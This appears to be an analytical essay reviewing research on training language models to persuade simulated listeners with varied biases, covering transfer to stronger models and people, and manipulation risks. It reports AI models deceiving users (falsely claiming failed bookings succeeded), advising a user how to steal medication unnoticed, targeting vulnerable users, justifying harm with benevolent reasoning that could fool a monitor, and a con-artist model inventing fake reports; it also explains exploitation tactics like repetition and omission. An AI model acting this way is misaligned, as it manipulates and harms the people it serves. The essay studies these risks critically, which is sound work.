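The fifth premise behind mixed training is that its benefits carry over to listeners the Sender never practised on. A listener can be new in several ways. The table lists them, starting with the kind of transfer that is easiest to claim, and shows where the available results fit.

| Step | What is new in the test | What varies | Results for trained agents |
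|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The parameters of a familiar rule | Bias | Old Bailey Senders against courts with new parameters |
| 2 | The rule itself | Bias | Bayesian-only Old Bailey Senders against four other rules |
| 3 | The model, at similar strength | Model | A Sender with 3 billion weights against two unfamiliar models |
| 4 | The model, at greater strength | Model | A Sender with 4 billion weights against two commercial models |
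| 5 | A human replaces the model | Both | A bargaining and fundraising agent with 20 crowdworkers |

A "stronger" model here means one that is more capable than the model that played the Receiver in training. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the steps above it. For example, a Sender might do well against a stronger model that plays familiar types of listener but fail against a listener with an unfamiliar updating rule.

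### The claim about GPT-5-mini

Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that mixed training helps "even when persuading GPT-5-mini", a much more capable model than the Senders, which have only seven or eight billion weights. GPT-5-mini played the court in every training game as well as every test game, although the "even" suggests a harder target than the Senders were used to. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to persuade a larger one by practising on it thousands of times. It doesn't show that the same skills work on a larger model the Sender has never trained against, so it doesn't reach step four.

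GPT-5-mini is also no longer close to the frontier. OpenAI released it in August 2025 alongside the larger GPT-5. On a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. That is about as large a rise as the one from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o1 in December 2024. Nobody can infer from the Old Bailey results how the Senders would do against a model that strong.

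The test games included some new parameters, which puts them on step one. In explanation-based courts, the strength of the bias, λ, went up to 20 instead of 10, so about half of these courts, or one test game in ten, had a stronger bias than any court in training. But the extended range hardly tests the Senders, because a higher λ makes a court react more strongly to the evidence, and courts with the stronger bias are therefore easier to convince than the familiar ones when the evidence points to guilt.

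The courts with parameters estimated from real Old Bailey sessions were a harder test, on which mixed training helped Llama and Qwen a great deal but did not help Mistral. GPT-5-mini played every court, so the test does not show whether the gains carry over to humans, even though the parameters come from human verdicts. All the courts followed Grether's model, which the mixed-trained Senders had practised on and the Bayesian-only Senders had not. The result therefore belongs on step one for mixed training and on step two for Bayesian-only training.

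### An unfamiliar rule

Cheng and colleagues tested only models trained to play the Receiver on the three held-out updating rules, so no Sender trained on a mix of rules was tested on a rule absent from its training.

Four of the five rules in the main test were new to the Bayesian-only Senders, and Llama's results show that some of its skill carried over to the new rules. Bayesian-only training raised Llama's average belief change by 0.120. Bayesian courts made up about a fifth of the games, and the trained Llama scored 0.454 with them. Even if the untrained model had not moved these courts at all, they could explain at most 0.454/5, or 0.091, of the rise. At least about a quarter of the improvement must therefore come from rules Llama had never practised on. If the untrained model did as well with Bayesian courts as with the others, the share is over 70%.

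Training Senders on one rule also helped them with four others, as would be expected if the same speeches work best on nearly every court. This is encouraging for transfer, but it counts against the argument that Senders need varied listeners.

Cheng and colleagues could run the missing test by playing their six trained Senders against the three held-out rules for 100 games each, which would take only 5,400 replies from the court. Correlation neglect would be the most informative rule to test, because a listener who counts repeated evidence twice rewards repetition, and none of the five training rules does so when the court follows it exactly. A mixed-trained Sender might discover this during the game if it has learned to find out how its listener thinks, but would not if it has learned a single good speech.

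### Another model of similar strength

Cheng and You trained a Sender, Llama-3.2-3B, against only one Receiver, Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested it on that Receiver and on two from other developers. The scores measure how far the Receiver's stance moved towards the Sender's side on a seven-point scale, averaged over four collections of controversial claims. PPO and GRPO are the two training algorithms.

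| Receiver | Rounds | Untrained Sender | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 1 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training helped in all twelve comparisons, including the eight with unfamiliar Receivers. Cheng and You conclude that the Sender did not simply learn to exploit the architecture of the model it trained with. After PPO in three rounds, the gain was 0.33 points with Mistral, compared with 0.17 with the training Receiver.

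How well the skill transferred depends on the measure, though. Relative to the untrained Sender's score, PPO raises the three-round score by 81% with Llama, 25% with Mistral and 8% with Qwen. Mistral is so easily persuaded that even the untrained Sender moves it by 1.34 points.

The gain with Qwen is also small enough that it could be due to chance, though the result with Mistral is much more secure. Cheng and You give no margins of error for these scores. If stance changes vary between claims with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error is about 0.05 for an average over the 475 test claims and about 0.065 for the difference between two such averages. Qwen's three-round gains of 0.06 and 0.07 are about that size. Running the same claims through both Senders would reduce the error somewhat. On claims from the Reddit forum *Change My View*, Qwen's score fell slightly after training,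 from 0.69 to 0.65 or 0.66.

Switching the Receiver changes the score far more than training the Sender does. Moving from Llama to Mistral adds 1.13 points to the untrained Sender's three-round score, several times what any training added. Which Receivers are easiest to persuade also depends on the Sender. The untrained Sender moves Qwen much further than Llama over three rounds, but when Cheng and You used DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, as the Sender, it moved Llama by 1.27 points and Qwen by 1.06. Llama seems to resist weak arguments and respond to good ones, so a Sender's score with one Receiver does not reliably predict its score with another.

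All three Receivers had the same instructions, so the experiment varies the model but not its bias. It also has only one training condition, so it doesn't test whether a Sender that had practised on all three models, or on a Llama with several updating rules, would have transferred better or worse.

### Stronger models

The best evidence on step four comes from *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. The Sender, Qwen3-4B, tries to get a simulated person to agree to a request, such as adopting a new hospital protocol. In training, the Receiver, Qwen3-14B, plays people with hidden profiles, each of which includes one of four reasons for resisting: a firm belief, a threat to identity, a dislike of pressure, or ambivalence.

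Its training method, PROBE-RPO, takes part of the reward from inside the Receiver. After each turn, the program puts three yes/no questions to a copy of the Receiver, such as whether it is now more open to the proposal than before. It reads the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and computes a score for each question:

s = p(yes) − p(no)

The reward for the turn is half the average change in the three scores. A final reward depends on the Receiver's decision and on another model's rating of the conversation. Because the turn reward depends so closely on one model's probabilities, the Sender could easily learn that model's quirks, so testing on other models is especially important.

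PROBE-RPO raised full acceptance by the training Receiver from 5.0% to 52.5% on 120 new scenarios. The researchers then used two models absent from training, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, as Receivers on 60 of those scenarios. Both persuaded better than Qwen3-14B in the main test, which suggests they are stronger at this kind of task. The table shows full acceptance rates for the trained Sender and for three models that had instructions but no persuasion training.

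| Receiver | Trained Qwen3-4B as Sender | GPT-5.6 Luna as Sender | Claude Haiku 4.5 as Sender | Qwen3-14B as Sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 51.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 10.0% |

The trained Sender has the highest success rate with every Receiver. With 60 scenarios and one conversation for each, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the drop from 51.7% to 45.0% could be due to chance. If conditional acceptance also counts as success, the trained Sender no longer leads with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Receiver, but ties with GPT-5.6 Luna at 76.7%.

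The comparison leaves out the untrained Qwen3-4B, so it doesn't measure how much training helped with the new Receivers. Qwen3-14B's results allow a rough estimate. With the training Receiver, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 5% on the full set and Qwen3-14B scored 15%. If the untrained Qwen3-4B would also have done worse than Qwen3-14B with the new Receivers, training added at least 63 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and 35 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Gains that large would be strong evidence of transfer, but measuring them directly would take only 120 more conversations.

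GPT-5.6 Luna was easier to persuade than the weaker model the Sender had practised on. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily harder to persuade, and a good result at step four doesn't mean that the Sender can persuade stubborn listeners.

The results for each type of resistance are more troubling for attempts to specify a bias in a prompt. The scenario counts in brackets follow from the reported percentages.

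| Reason for resisting | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm belief (24) | 58% | 75% | 50% |
| Threat to identity (20) | 65% | 80% | 30% |
| Dislike of pressure (8) | 38% | 75% | 63% |
| Ambivalence (8) | 13% | 63% | 50% |

People whose identity feels threatened are the easiest to persuade when Qwen3-14B or GPT-5.6 Luna plays them and the hardest when Claude Haiku 4.5 does. The last two rows are very rough because each scenario is worth 12.5 points, and the researchers warn that any claim about which type is hardest to persuade should name the model. The same description evidently produces a listener with different biases in each model, so the five kinds of court that GPT-5-mini plays in the Old Bailey game may behave differently when another model plays them.

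Much of the environment also stayed the same when the model changed. Every simulated person received the same written procedure for deciding when to accept, refuse or end the conversation. Every Sender received advice suited to this procedure, and the researchers acknowledge that success partly measures how well a system follows it. They trained on all four types of resistance but never on only one, so the experiment can't show whether variety helped the Sender's gains carry over.

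A preprint from August 2026 varies the model during training instead. Its curriculum begins with easily persuaded models, and success against GPT-4o-mini rises from 25% to 38%. An easy start could help because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt earns the same reward, as happens when a beginner always fails. The result counts as step four only if GPT-4o-mini was absent from the curriculum and stronger than the models in it. GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024, so it is now a modest target. The curriculum also orders models by how easily they are persuaded, rather than varying the updating rule.

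### Learning the simulator's tastes

Transfer fails when a Sender learns what pleases its practice partner and nobody else. Mixed training can't prevent this if the same model plays every type of listener. Suppose that GPT-5-mini overrates an ornate style of speech. It treats a plain speech as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, as any other model would, but it gives an ornate one a ratio of 9, where another model would give it only 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the courts end at these beliefs:

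| Court | Plain speech | Ornate speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini, affine distortion, χ = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5-mini, under-inference, β = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini, over-inference, β = 2 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Another model, Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The ornate speech wins under every rule, so mixed training would teach it just as strongly as Bayesian-only training. Varying the model that simulates the courts would help. If only one practice court in three rated the ornate speech as highly as GPT-5-mini does, that speech would bring Bayesian courts to 0.77 on average, and the plain speech would win.

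There is good evidence that agents pick up their simulator's preferences. In *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined four dialogue planners, systems that choose a strategy for each message, on price bargaining, charity appeals and emotional support. One was the bargaining and fundraising agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained with forty simulated users.

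In each set-up, one language model speaks for the agent, one plays the user, and a third, the critic, scores the conversation. Huang and colleagues tried GPT-4.1, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B in every role, which gives 27 combinations for each planner and task. They then compared how often the planner used each strategy, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical use).

In price bargaining, changing only the model behind the agent or the critic left the similarity between agents' preferred strategies at 0.6 to 0.8. Changing the simulated user lowered it to between 0.2 and 0.4 in price bargaining and between 0.1 and 0.3 in emotional support. The simulated user therefore affected the agent's preferred strategies more than either of the other models did, so two agents trained with the same algorithm and data can prefer quite different strategies if different models simulated their users.

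Some of the planners also became very repetitive. Huang and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero if an agent always uses the same strategy and rises as its choices spread out. For charity appeals with GPT-4.1, entropy was 2.08 with ordinary prompting and 0.26 with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In bits, 0.26 is the entropy of an agent that uses one strategy about 96% of the time and a second one for the rest.

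The agents' narrow repertoires are suspicious because their preferred strategies change with the simulator. Using one approach repeatedly would make sense if it worked best on everyone, but then the agents should have learned similar strategies whichever model they practised on.

Giving the simulated users varied personalities did not reduce the planners' bias towards certain strategies. Huang and colleagues compared planners with and without the same kind of personality and decision-making profiles that Zhang and colleagues used, and the bias score was higher with the profiles in all 36 comparisons. Huang and colleagues write that personas make the bias worse, but that conclusion is less safe. They report that the difference is not statistically significant, and the 36 comparisons aren't independent because they share planners and models.

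This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that forty users produced a more successful agent than one user did. Both findings can be true because success in simulation is different from breadth of strategy. Varied users may teach an agent which strategy works on each persona while leaving it dependent on how one language model acts out those personas. Neither study measured success with personas across several Receiver models, a comparison that would show how much variety helps transfer.

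In one published negotiation, a simulated seller of a sofa and loveseat comes down from $550 to $420 in six concessions while the buyer criticises the furniture and makes threats. Huang and colleagues attribute the concessions to the model's compliant character. A human seller might have stopped replying after the second threat, but the buyer would never have encountered that outcome in training.

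Overfitting can happen even when the Receiver's model stays the same. *Implicit Beliefs* compares three training runs that gave different weights to the yes/no questions. The run with the highest weight had the best peak acceptance rate in training, at 58%, compared with 52% for the medium-weight run. On new scenarios, however, its best version reached only 30.0%, the lowest of the three, while the medium-weight run reached 52.5%. Between steps 60 and 80, the highest-weight run's acceptance rate rose in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the new scenarios. A rising reward curve, such as those Cheng and colleagues publish for their Senders, is therefore weak evidence that a Sender has become more persuasive until someone tests it on listeners outside the training loop.

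### Humans

Most of these studies did not test their agents on humans. The Old Bailey Senders argued only with GPT-5-mini. Cheng and You recruited 45 people to judge a simulated Receiver's reactions, but did not try to persuade them. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* lists the lack of human evaluation among its limitations and adds that no human study validated its profiles. Huang and colleagues make claims about real-world effectiveness but tested their planners only in simulation.

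Zhang and colleagues' experiment with 20 crowdworkers comes closest to testing mixed training on humans, but it couldn't separate the effect of training with forty simulated users from the effect of the agent's guesses about the other person.

The same experiment gives clearer evidence that gains from training with only one simulated user may not carry over to people. The agent trained this way did much better than the untrained model in simulation, but not consistently better with people. With only 50 conversations per agent, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

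Practicing with varied partners made agents better at playing cooperative games with people. But those agents shared a goal with their human partners and didn't have to change anyone's beliefs.

Training on human data avoids much of the problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They used records of earlier conversations to train a model that predicts how far a reply will change a person's mind. The persuading model then drafts several replies and sends the one predicted to change the person's mind most. The researchers report that training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, measured by the opinions of the people who talked to them.

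This approach reaches step five directly. The conversations come from real people, so the data contain human biases in roughly their natural proportions, at least for the population that takes online surveys, and nobody has to decide what share of listeners over-infer. The prediction model is still a kind of simulated listener, and a persuader could in principle exploit its errors. But choosing among a few drafts gives the persuader fewer chances to do so than thousands of training games would, and the final test with people would reveal whether it had.

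Hackenburg and colleagues also found that adapting arguments to what the model knew about the person (personalisation) mattered less than training and prompting. This weakens the case for adapting to each listener but doesn't settle the question, because their models had information such as people's demographics and initial opinions, which may reveal little about how someone weighs evidence.

The same group's more recent paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results leave little doubt that AI can persuade people. To find out what practice on varied simulated people adds, though, researchers have to compare two Senders that differ only in their practice partners.

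Such a comparison would be affordable for the Old Bailey Senders. Each participant could state a probability of guilt before and after reading one prosecution, by either a Bayesian-only or a mixed-trained Sender. The main obstacle is how much people's responses vary. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, about half of the participants moved by 0.04 on average and the rest by 0.44, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.2. The average gain from mixing was only 0.035 in simulation. Detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take about 500 people per Sender. If each took as long and earned as much as a worker in Cheng and colleagues' annotation study, 1,000 people would cost about $3,000.

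The largest effect in the paper is the 0.183 gain from mixing for Llama on the courts fitted to real sessions. If mixing helped Senders as much when they faced people, a small pilot with about 20 people per Sender would be enough to detect the gain, but it would probably miss an effect of the paper's average size.

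## When adapting to a person's biases becomes manipulation

The Old Bailey Senders earn reward when the court becomes more confident of guilt, whether or not the defendant is guilty. They can therefore earn as much reward by misleading a juror about an innocent defendant as by giving her a clear account of a guilty one.

A Sender could learn to raise its score by explaining true evidence so that different people can follow it. It could also learn to exploit a listener's bias, choosing and arranging true statements so that the bias leads her to a belief the evidence doesn't support. Or it could learn to deceive her by stating or implying something false.

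Exploitation needs its own category because it can do great harm without any false statements. In the theoretical game, a Bayesian judge who knows the prosecutor's scheme never does worse on average by listening to him, and is right in 70% of cases with or without his evidence. A judge who neglects correlation can do worse by listening, because she treats copies of the same evidence as independent. When the prosecutor sends her ten copies of one weak test result, she convicts 94% of defendants and is right in only 36% of cases.

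### One robbery trial and two jurors

The trial of George Gowens for robbing Ann Griffiths of a banknote shows that the categories don't always coincide. Isabella Macdaniel, a neighbour, saw the blows but knew about the theft only because Griffiths told her afterwards. Robert Brown, an officer, gave testimony that helped Gowens.

Suppose a juror starts with a 0.5 probability that Gowens is guilty. Griffiths's claim is four times as likely if Gowens is guilty, and Brown's testimony is eight times as likely if he is innocent. Macdaniel's report of the theft adds nothing to Griffiths's own claim. The odds of guilt are then 4/8, which is a probability of 0.33. The table shows where three jurors end up if they take the prosecutor's account at face value. The conservative juror has χ = 0.5.

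| What the prosecutor does | Bayesian | Conservative | Neglects correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents all the evidence and the theft claim once | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Presents Macdaniel's report as a separate item | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Leaves out Brown | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Falsely says that Macdaniel saw the theft | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The clear account in the top row leaves every juror's belief below 0.5, so the Sender's reward is negative in all three columns. Training on belief change would teach the Sender to do something other than give the clear account.

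Repeating the claim works only on the juror who neglects correlation, and it moves her exactly as far as the lie does. A rule against false statements would protect the conservative juror from the lie, but repetition would still mislead the other juror just as much.

Leaving out Brown works on every juror, including the Bayesian, because it exploits the juror's trust that the account is complete. In the real trial, Gowens's lawyer questioned Brown. One-sided selection is normal for a prosecutor facing an opponent, but nobody speaks for the defendant in the Old Bailey game, so nothing corrects it.

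The conservative juror shows why the accuracy of the final belief can't be the only test. Even after the clear account, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.42, which is too high. To bring her down to the accurate 0.33, a Sender would have to mislead her into thinking Brown's testimony was 20 times as likely if Gowens was innocent, when it was only eight times as likely.

One useful test is whether the method would still work if the listener knew about it. If a prosecutor admits that Macdaniel is only repeating Griffiths, the repetition no longer helps the case. But the prosecutor can tell the conservative juror that people often underrate testimony like Brown's, and explain why it matters, without becoming less persuasive.

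Real speeches can be hard to classify. In the printed speech against Edward Basset, the mixed-trained Sender concedes that the neighbour couldn't definitely identify what Basset was carrying, yet describes "a bundle that matches the stolen items". Cheng and colleagues didn't count misleading statements, so nobody knows whether mixed training makes them more or less common. The explanation-based courts in the mixture could encourage them, because these courts rely on the Sender for causal links and are told not to infer their own. An invented link may therefore persuade them as well as a real one.

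### Training on users who differ in vulnerability

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can produce targeted manipulation comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to please simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. In each round, another model rated the replies from the user's point of view, and the training algorithm reinforced the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth.

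When every user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. For example, if a booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

For the therapy setting, the researchers then mixed two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, described in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The others, described as independent, preferred good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the rest properly.

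The word "gullible" in a profile might seem to give the answer away, so the researchers repeated the experiment with other cues, in a population that was half vulnerable:

- When the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the personality descriptions.
- When the profiles were identical, the model had to find out from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

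The error rate in the second case matters less when half the users are vulnerable than it would in a realistic population. If the same rates held with 2% vulnerable users, about 13 in 14 harmful conversations would be with people who dislike harmful replies. The model would then lose reward overall, so it would probably become more cautious. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to depend on the share of vulnerable users.

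The Old Bailey Senders showed little sign of adapting to the court, perhaps because the same strong speech works best in most of those courts. In the therapy conversations, encouragement gains reward with one user and loses it with another, so the model gets more reward if it can tell them apart. Practice with varied listeners is therefore most likely to teach targeting when people differ in what they reward and give some clue about which type they are.

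The usual safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples to the training data, even as 75% of it, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

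When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A Sender that misleads the conservative juror could similarly claim to be doing it for her own good. Williams and colleagues point out that the model's reasoning may not reflect what determined its reply, but the result suggests that a monitor shouldn't treat a kind motive in the written reasoning as proof of good behaviour.

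The researchers simulated all the users and built the vulnerability into the ratings, so the experiment shows what training does when such users exist but doesn't measure how many there are. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also learned harmful behaviour, though the test of larger models didn't include the 2% condition.

A milder case occurred with real users in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The model flattered users generally rather than targeting a vulnerable minority, so the incident supports the concern about user ratings but not the finding about targeting.

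### A con artist and a secret codeword

Cheng and colleagues used simulated people with different biases to test existing models for manipulation. They adapted two tests that OpenAI published in 2023. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get another model, which has $100, to donate money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword.

Six models played the manipulator, with GPT-5 or GPT-5-nano as the target. Each pair played 100 games of each test. One group of targets followed a mixture of Bayes' rule, affine distortion, motivated updating and Grether's model. The comparison group is described inconsistently, as having no instructions about updating in the paper's text but as Bayesian in its charts.

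The larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, did well with both groups. In the breakdown by updating rule, however, Claude Sonnet 4 posed "minimal risk" to Bayesian targets but often succeeded with the others, particularly those following Grether's model. These two findings are easier to reconcile if the comparison group had no instructions and wasn't Bayesian.

The paper shows the results only in charts. If the 100 mixed games were divided equally, each rule had about 25 games per pair. With so few games, a manipulator that never succeeded in them could still have a true success rate of up to 11%.

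A bigger problem, visible in the printed conversations, is that the targets' behaviour may depend on more than their updating rule. In one MakeMePay game, GPT-OSS-120B invents a watchdog's report, a sponsor who will match donations and a $5 rebate. The Bayesian target calls the report credible, agrees to give $20 and later raises this to $30. Bayes' rule specifies how to combine evidence but not how likely a stranger is to make up a report, so a person can update perfectly and still be easy to cheat if she trusts the wrong source.

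In another game, the target follows Grether's model with β = 0.17, so it should react weakly to evidence (under-inference). It agrees to donate $40 in the first two rounds and nothing in the third. It changes its mind because of its payoff formula, not under-inference. It notices that the social benefit in the formula doesn't depend on the size of the donation, so any donation only costs it money.

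The printed MakeMeSay games are even less like manipulation, because the targets know there is a codeword and believe they are supposed to say it. In one game, the target puts a 90% probability on "suede" and deliberately uses the word in its reply. A high success rate in such games shows that the manipulator gives good hints and the target guesses well. MakeMeSay was originally meant to test whether a model could influence someone who didn't know what it wanted.

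The result for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore a good reason to test models on more kinds of listener, but it doesn't reliably measure how dangerous that model is to people.

### What tests with rational listeners miss

Suppose a model gets money from 2% of Bayesian targets and 40% of targets who over-infer. A test with only Bayesian targets would show a 2% success rate. If one person in ten over-infers, the model's actual success rate across the population is 5.8%, and almost 70% of its victims are people who over-infer.

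A test that includes biased listeners in realistic proportions can still miss manipulation of a small vulnerable group. If 2% of listeners are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them. If the sample includes two and the model manipulates only those two, the average manipulation rate is 2%. A better test would include enough listeners of each type to measure each type's manipulation rate separately, and would report the highest rate as well as the average.

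The vulnerable listeners in a test also have to give the cue that triggers the behaviour. For example, a test that never mentioned favourite colours would miss a model that had learned to target people who like red. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. They conclude that reliable checks require conversations like those in training, which outside testers usually don't have.

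Simulated people with specified updating rules would broaden these tests, but the rules don't cover weaknesses such as loneliness, dependence on a chatbot or misplaced trust in an official-looking report. Testers should also use several models to play the targets, because different models can respond differently when given the same description.

### Training models to resist bad persuasion

The same methods can train a listener, which is useful for AI agents that negotiate or read arguments on someone's behalf. But a model that refuses to change its mind would be a bad adviser.

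Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on both skills. Two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the program generated several alternative replies, some persuasive and some instructed to accept or resist, so that the conversation branched into a tree. It then scored each reply y by the answers it led to:

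s(y) = correct(y) + sum of the scores of the replies that follow y

Here correct(y) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that only says "I disagree" can score well if it leads to the right answer later. The training taught models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies. Persuasion-Balanced Training used equal numbers of examples in which the model should resist persuasion and examples in which it should accept it. The other two versions each used only one kind.

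The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first column shows how often the model adopted a false claim after several rounds of persuasion. The other columns show its accuracy on trivia before and after a user replied, "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | Adopts false claim | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
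| Resist only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Resist-only training gave the lowest rate of false beliefs, but it also lowered the model's accuracy before anyone challenged it. The loss in accuracy varied greatly between the three training runs, so its average size is uncertain. Balanced training kept the original accuracy and almost removed the effect of the challenge.

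On a test with equal numbers of good and bad arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. When a strong and a weak model had to agree on an answer without this training, the team's accuracy could drop by 8.7 percentage points depending on which model went first. Balanced training also helped here, leaving little difference between the two orders.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model changes its answer when it rates the alternative as more plausible than its own. Judging by plausibility works for trivia because the model has often learned enough to recognise the right answer. It protects less well against exploitation, where every statement may be true. Macdaniel did say that Gowens had taken a note, and her statement is plausible, so to resist its repetition a juror has to ask how she knew.

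Cheng and colleagues' method for training Receivers could fill that gap, because rewarding accurate posteriors could teach a model to count repeated evidence only once. But so far they have trained only on roughly independent evidence, which gives a model no practice at spotting repetition.

### Rewards that count the listener's interests

Developers could also change what the Sender earns. In the Old Bailey game, the simplest option is to give the Sender the reward that Cheng and colleagues use for Receivers:

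reward = 1 − |μ − μ*|

Here μ is the court's final belief and μ* is the Bayesian posterior from all the evidence. In the Gowens trial, μ* is 0.33. With the juror who neglects correlation, the clear account scores 1.00, the repetition and the lie each score 0.67, and leaving out Brown scores 0.53. Repetition doesn't mislead the other two jurors, so with them the clear account ties with the repetition, and it beats the lie and the omission.

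This reward still gives the Sender a reason to exaggerate Brown's testimony to the conservative juror, so it needs a separate penalty for misleading statements. Because μ* depends on Gemini's ratings of the evidence, the Sender would also learn to move people toward the conclusion those ratings support, which is an improvement only if that conclusion is accurate. Trivia questions avoid this problem because they have known answers, but most subjects of real persuasion don't.

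Another option is to add the listener's payoff to the Sender's. In the prosecutor's game, let the prosecutor earn 1 for a conviction plus w for a correct verdict, and let f be the share of innocent defendants whom his investigation names as guilty. As long as the Bayesian judge still convicts on a "guilty" report, his average payoff is:

(0.3 + 0.7f) + w(1 − 0.7f) = 0.3 + w + 0.7f(1 − w)

If w is below 1, he does best with the largest f the judge will tolerate, which is three in seven, as before. If w is above 1, he does best with f = 0, a perfectly accurate investigation. Adding a small concern for the judge's interests therefore changes nothing in this game, though a developer might wrongly think it had solved the problem.

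In the bicycle sale, the buyer's and seller's gains always add up to $150 if they make a deal. A buyer agent rewarded for that total would have no reason to exploit the short-sighted seller, but it would also have no reason to bargain over the price. Few customers would want such an agent to negotiate for them. They may prefer one that bargains for their side within limits on its methods, such as a ban on false claims and invented deadlines.

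Whatever the formula, someone has to measure the listener's interests, and asking her right after the conversation is unreliable. In Williams and colleagues' study, vulnerable users gave high ratings to the advice that harmed them. Better measures might include whether she still agrees after hearing the other side, or whether she regrets the decision a month later. Both take longer and cost more than collecting a rating, and simulated listeners were supposed to avoid that time and expense.

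### Whether to publish the method

Cheng and colleagues argue in their impact statement that better simulations of human decisions could benefit economics, law and political science. Elsewhere, they suggest that such models could help lawyers prepare for court. They acknowledge that others could use similar techniques to deceive or manipulate vulnerable people, especially when those vulnerabilities are known. They recommend auditing training environments for harmful exploitation, studying possible misuse, and making models more rational so that persuasion doesn't leave the people they help worse off.

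The case against publication is that the paper gives nearly everything needed to repeat the training, including the prompts, the reward, the parameter ranges and the training settings. It also reports that models small enough for many people to run can persuade GPT-5-mini's courts better than GPT-5-mini itself. A fraudster could replace the court with a bank customer. The training method already works, but most of the suggested safeguards still need research.

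One reply is that most of the ingredients were already public. Grether published his formula in 1980, and GRPO appeared in 2024. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that they combined established techniques in an obvious way, so a company that wanted to optimise user ratings could have done the same without their work. They also say they don't recommend such training and hope their results will discourage it.

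That defence is stronger for Williams and colleagues, whose main result is a warning, than for Cheng and colleagues, who present a more persuasive Sender as a success. Even so, keeping mixed training secret would probably prevent little harm, because its average advantage over Bayesian-only training is small and nobody has shown that it works on people. A fraudster would also gain more from records of real conversations with victims.

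The simulated listeners and the trained Senders also carry different risks. Testers need varied listeners to find manipulative models, while a trained Sender is mainly useful to someone who wants to persuade. A researcher could publish the listeners and the test results but withhold the Sender's weights.

Cheng and colleagues could strengthen their case with data they probably already have. For trials with roughly independent evidence, their program can calculate the Bayesian posterior. Comparing that posterior with the court's final belief would show whether mixed-trained Senders leave courts better or worse informed than Bayesian-only Senders do.
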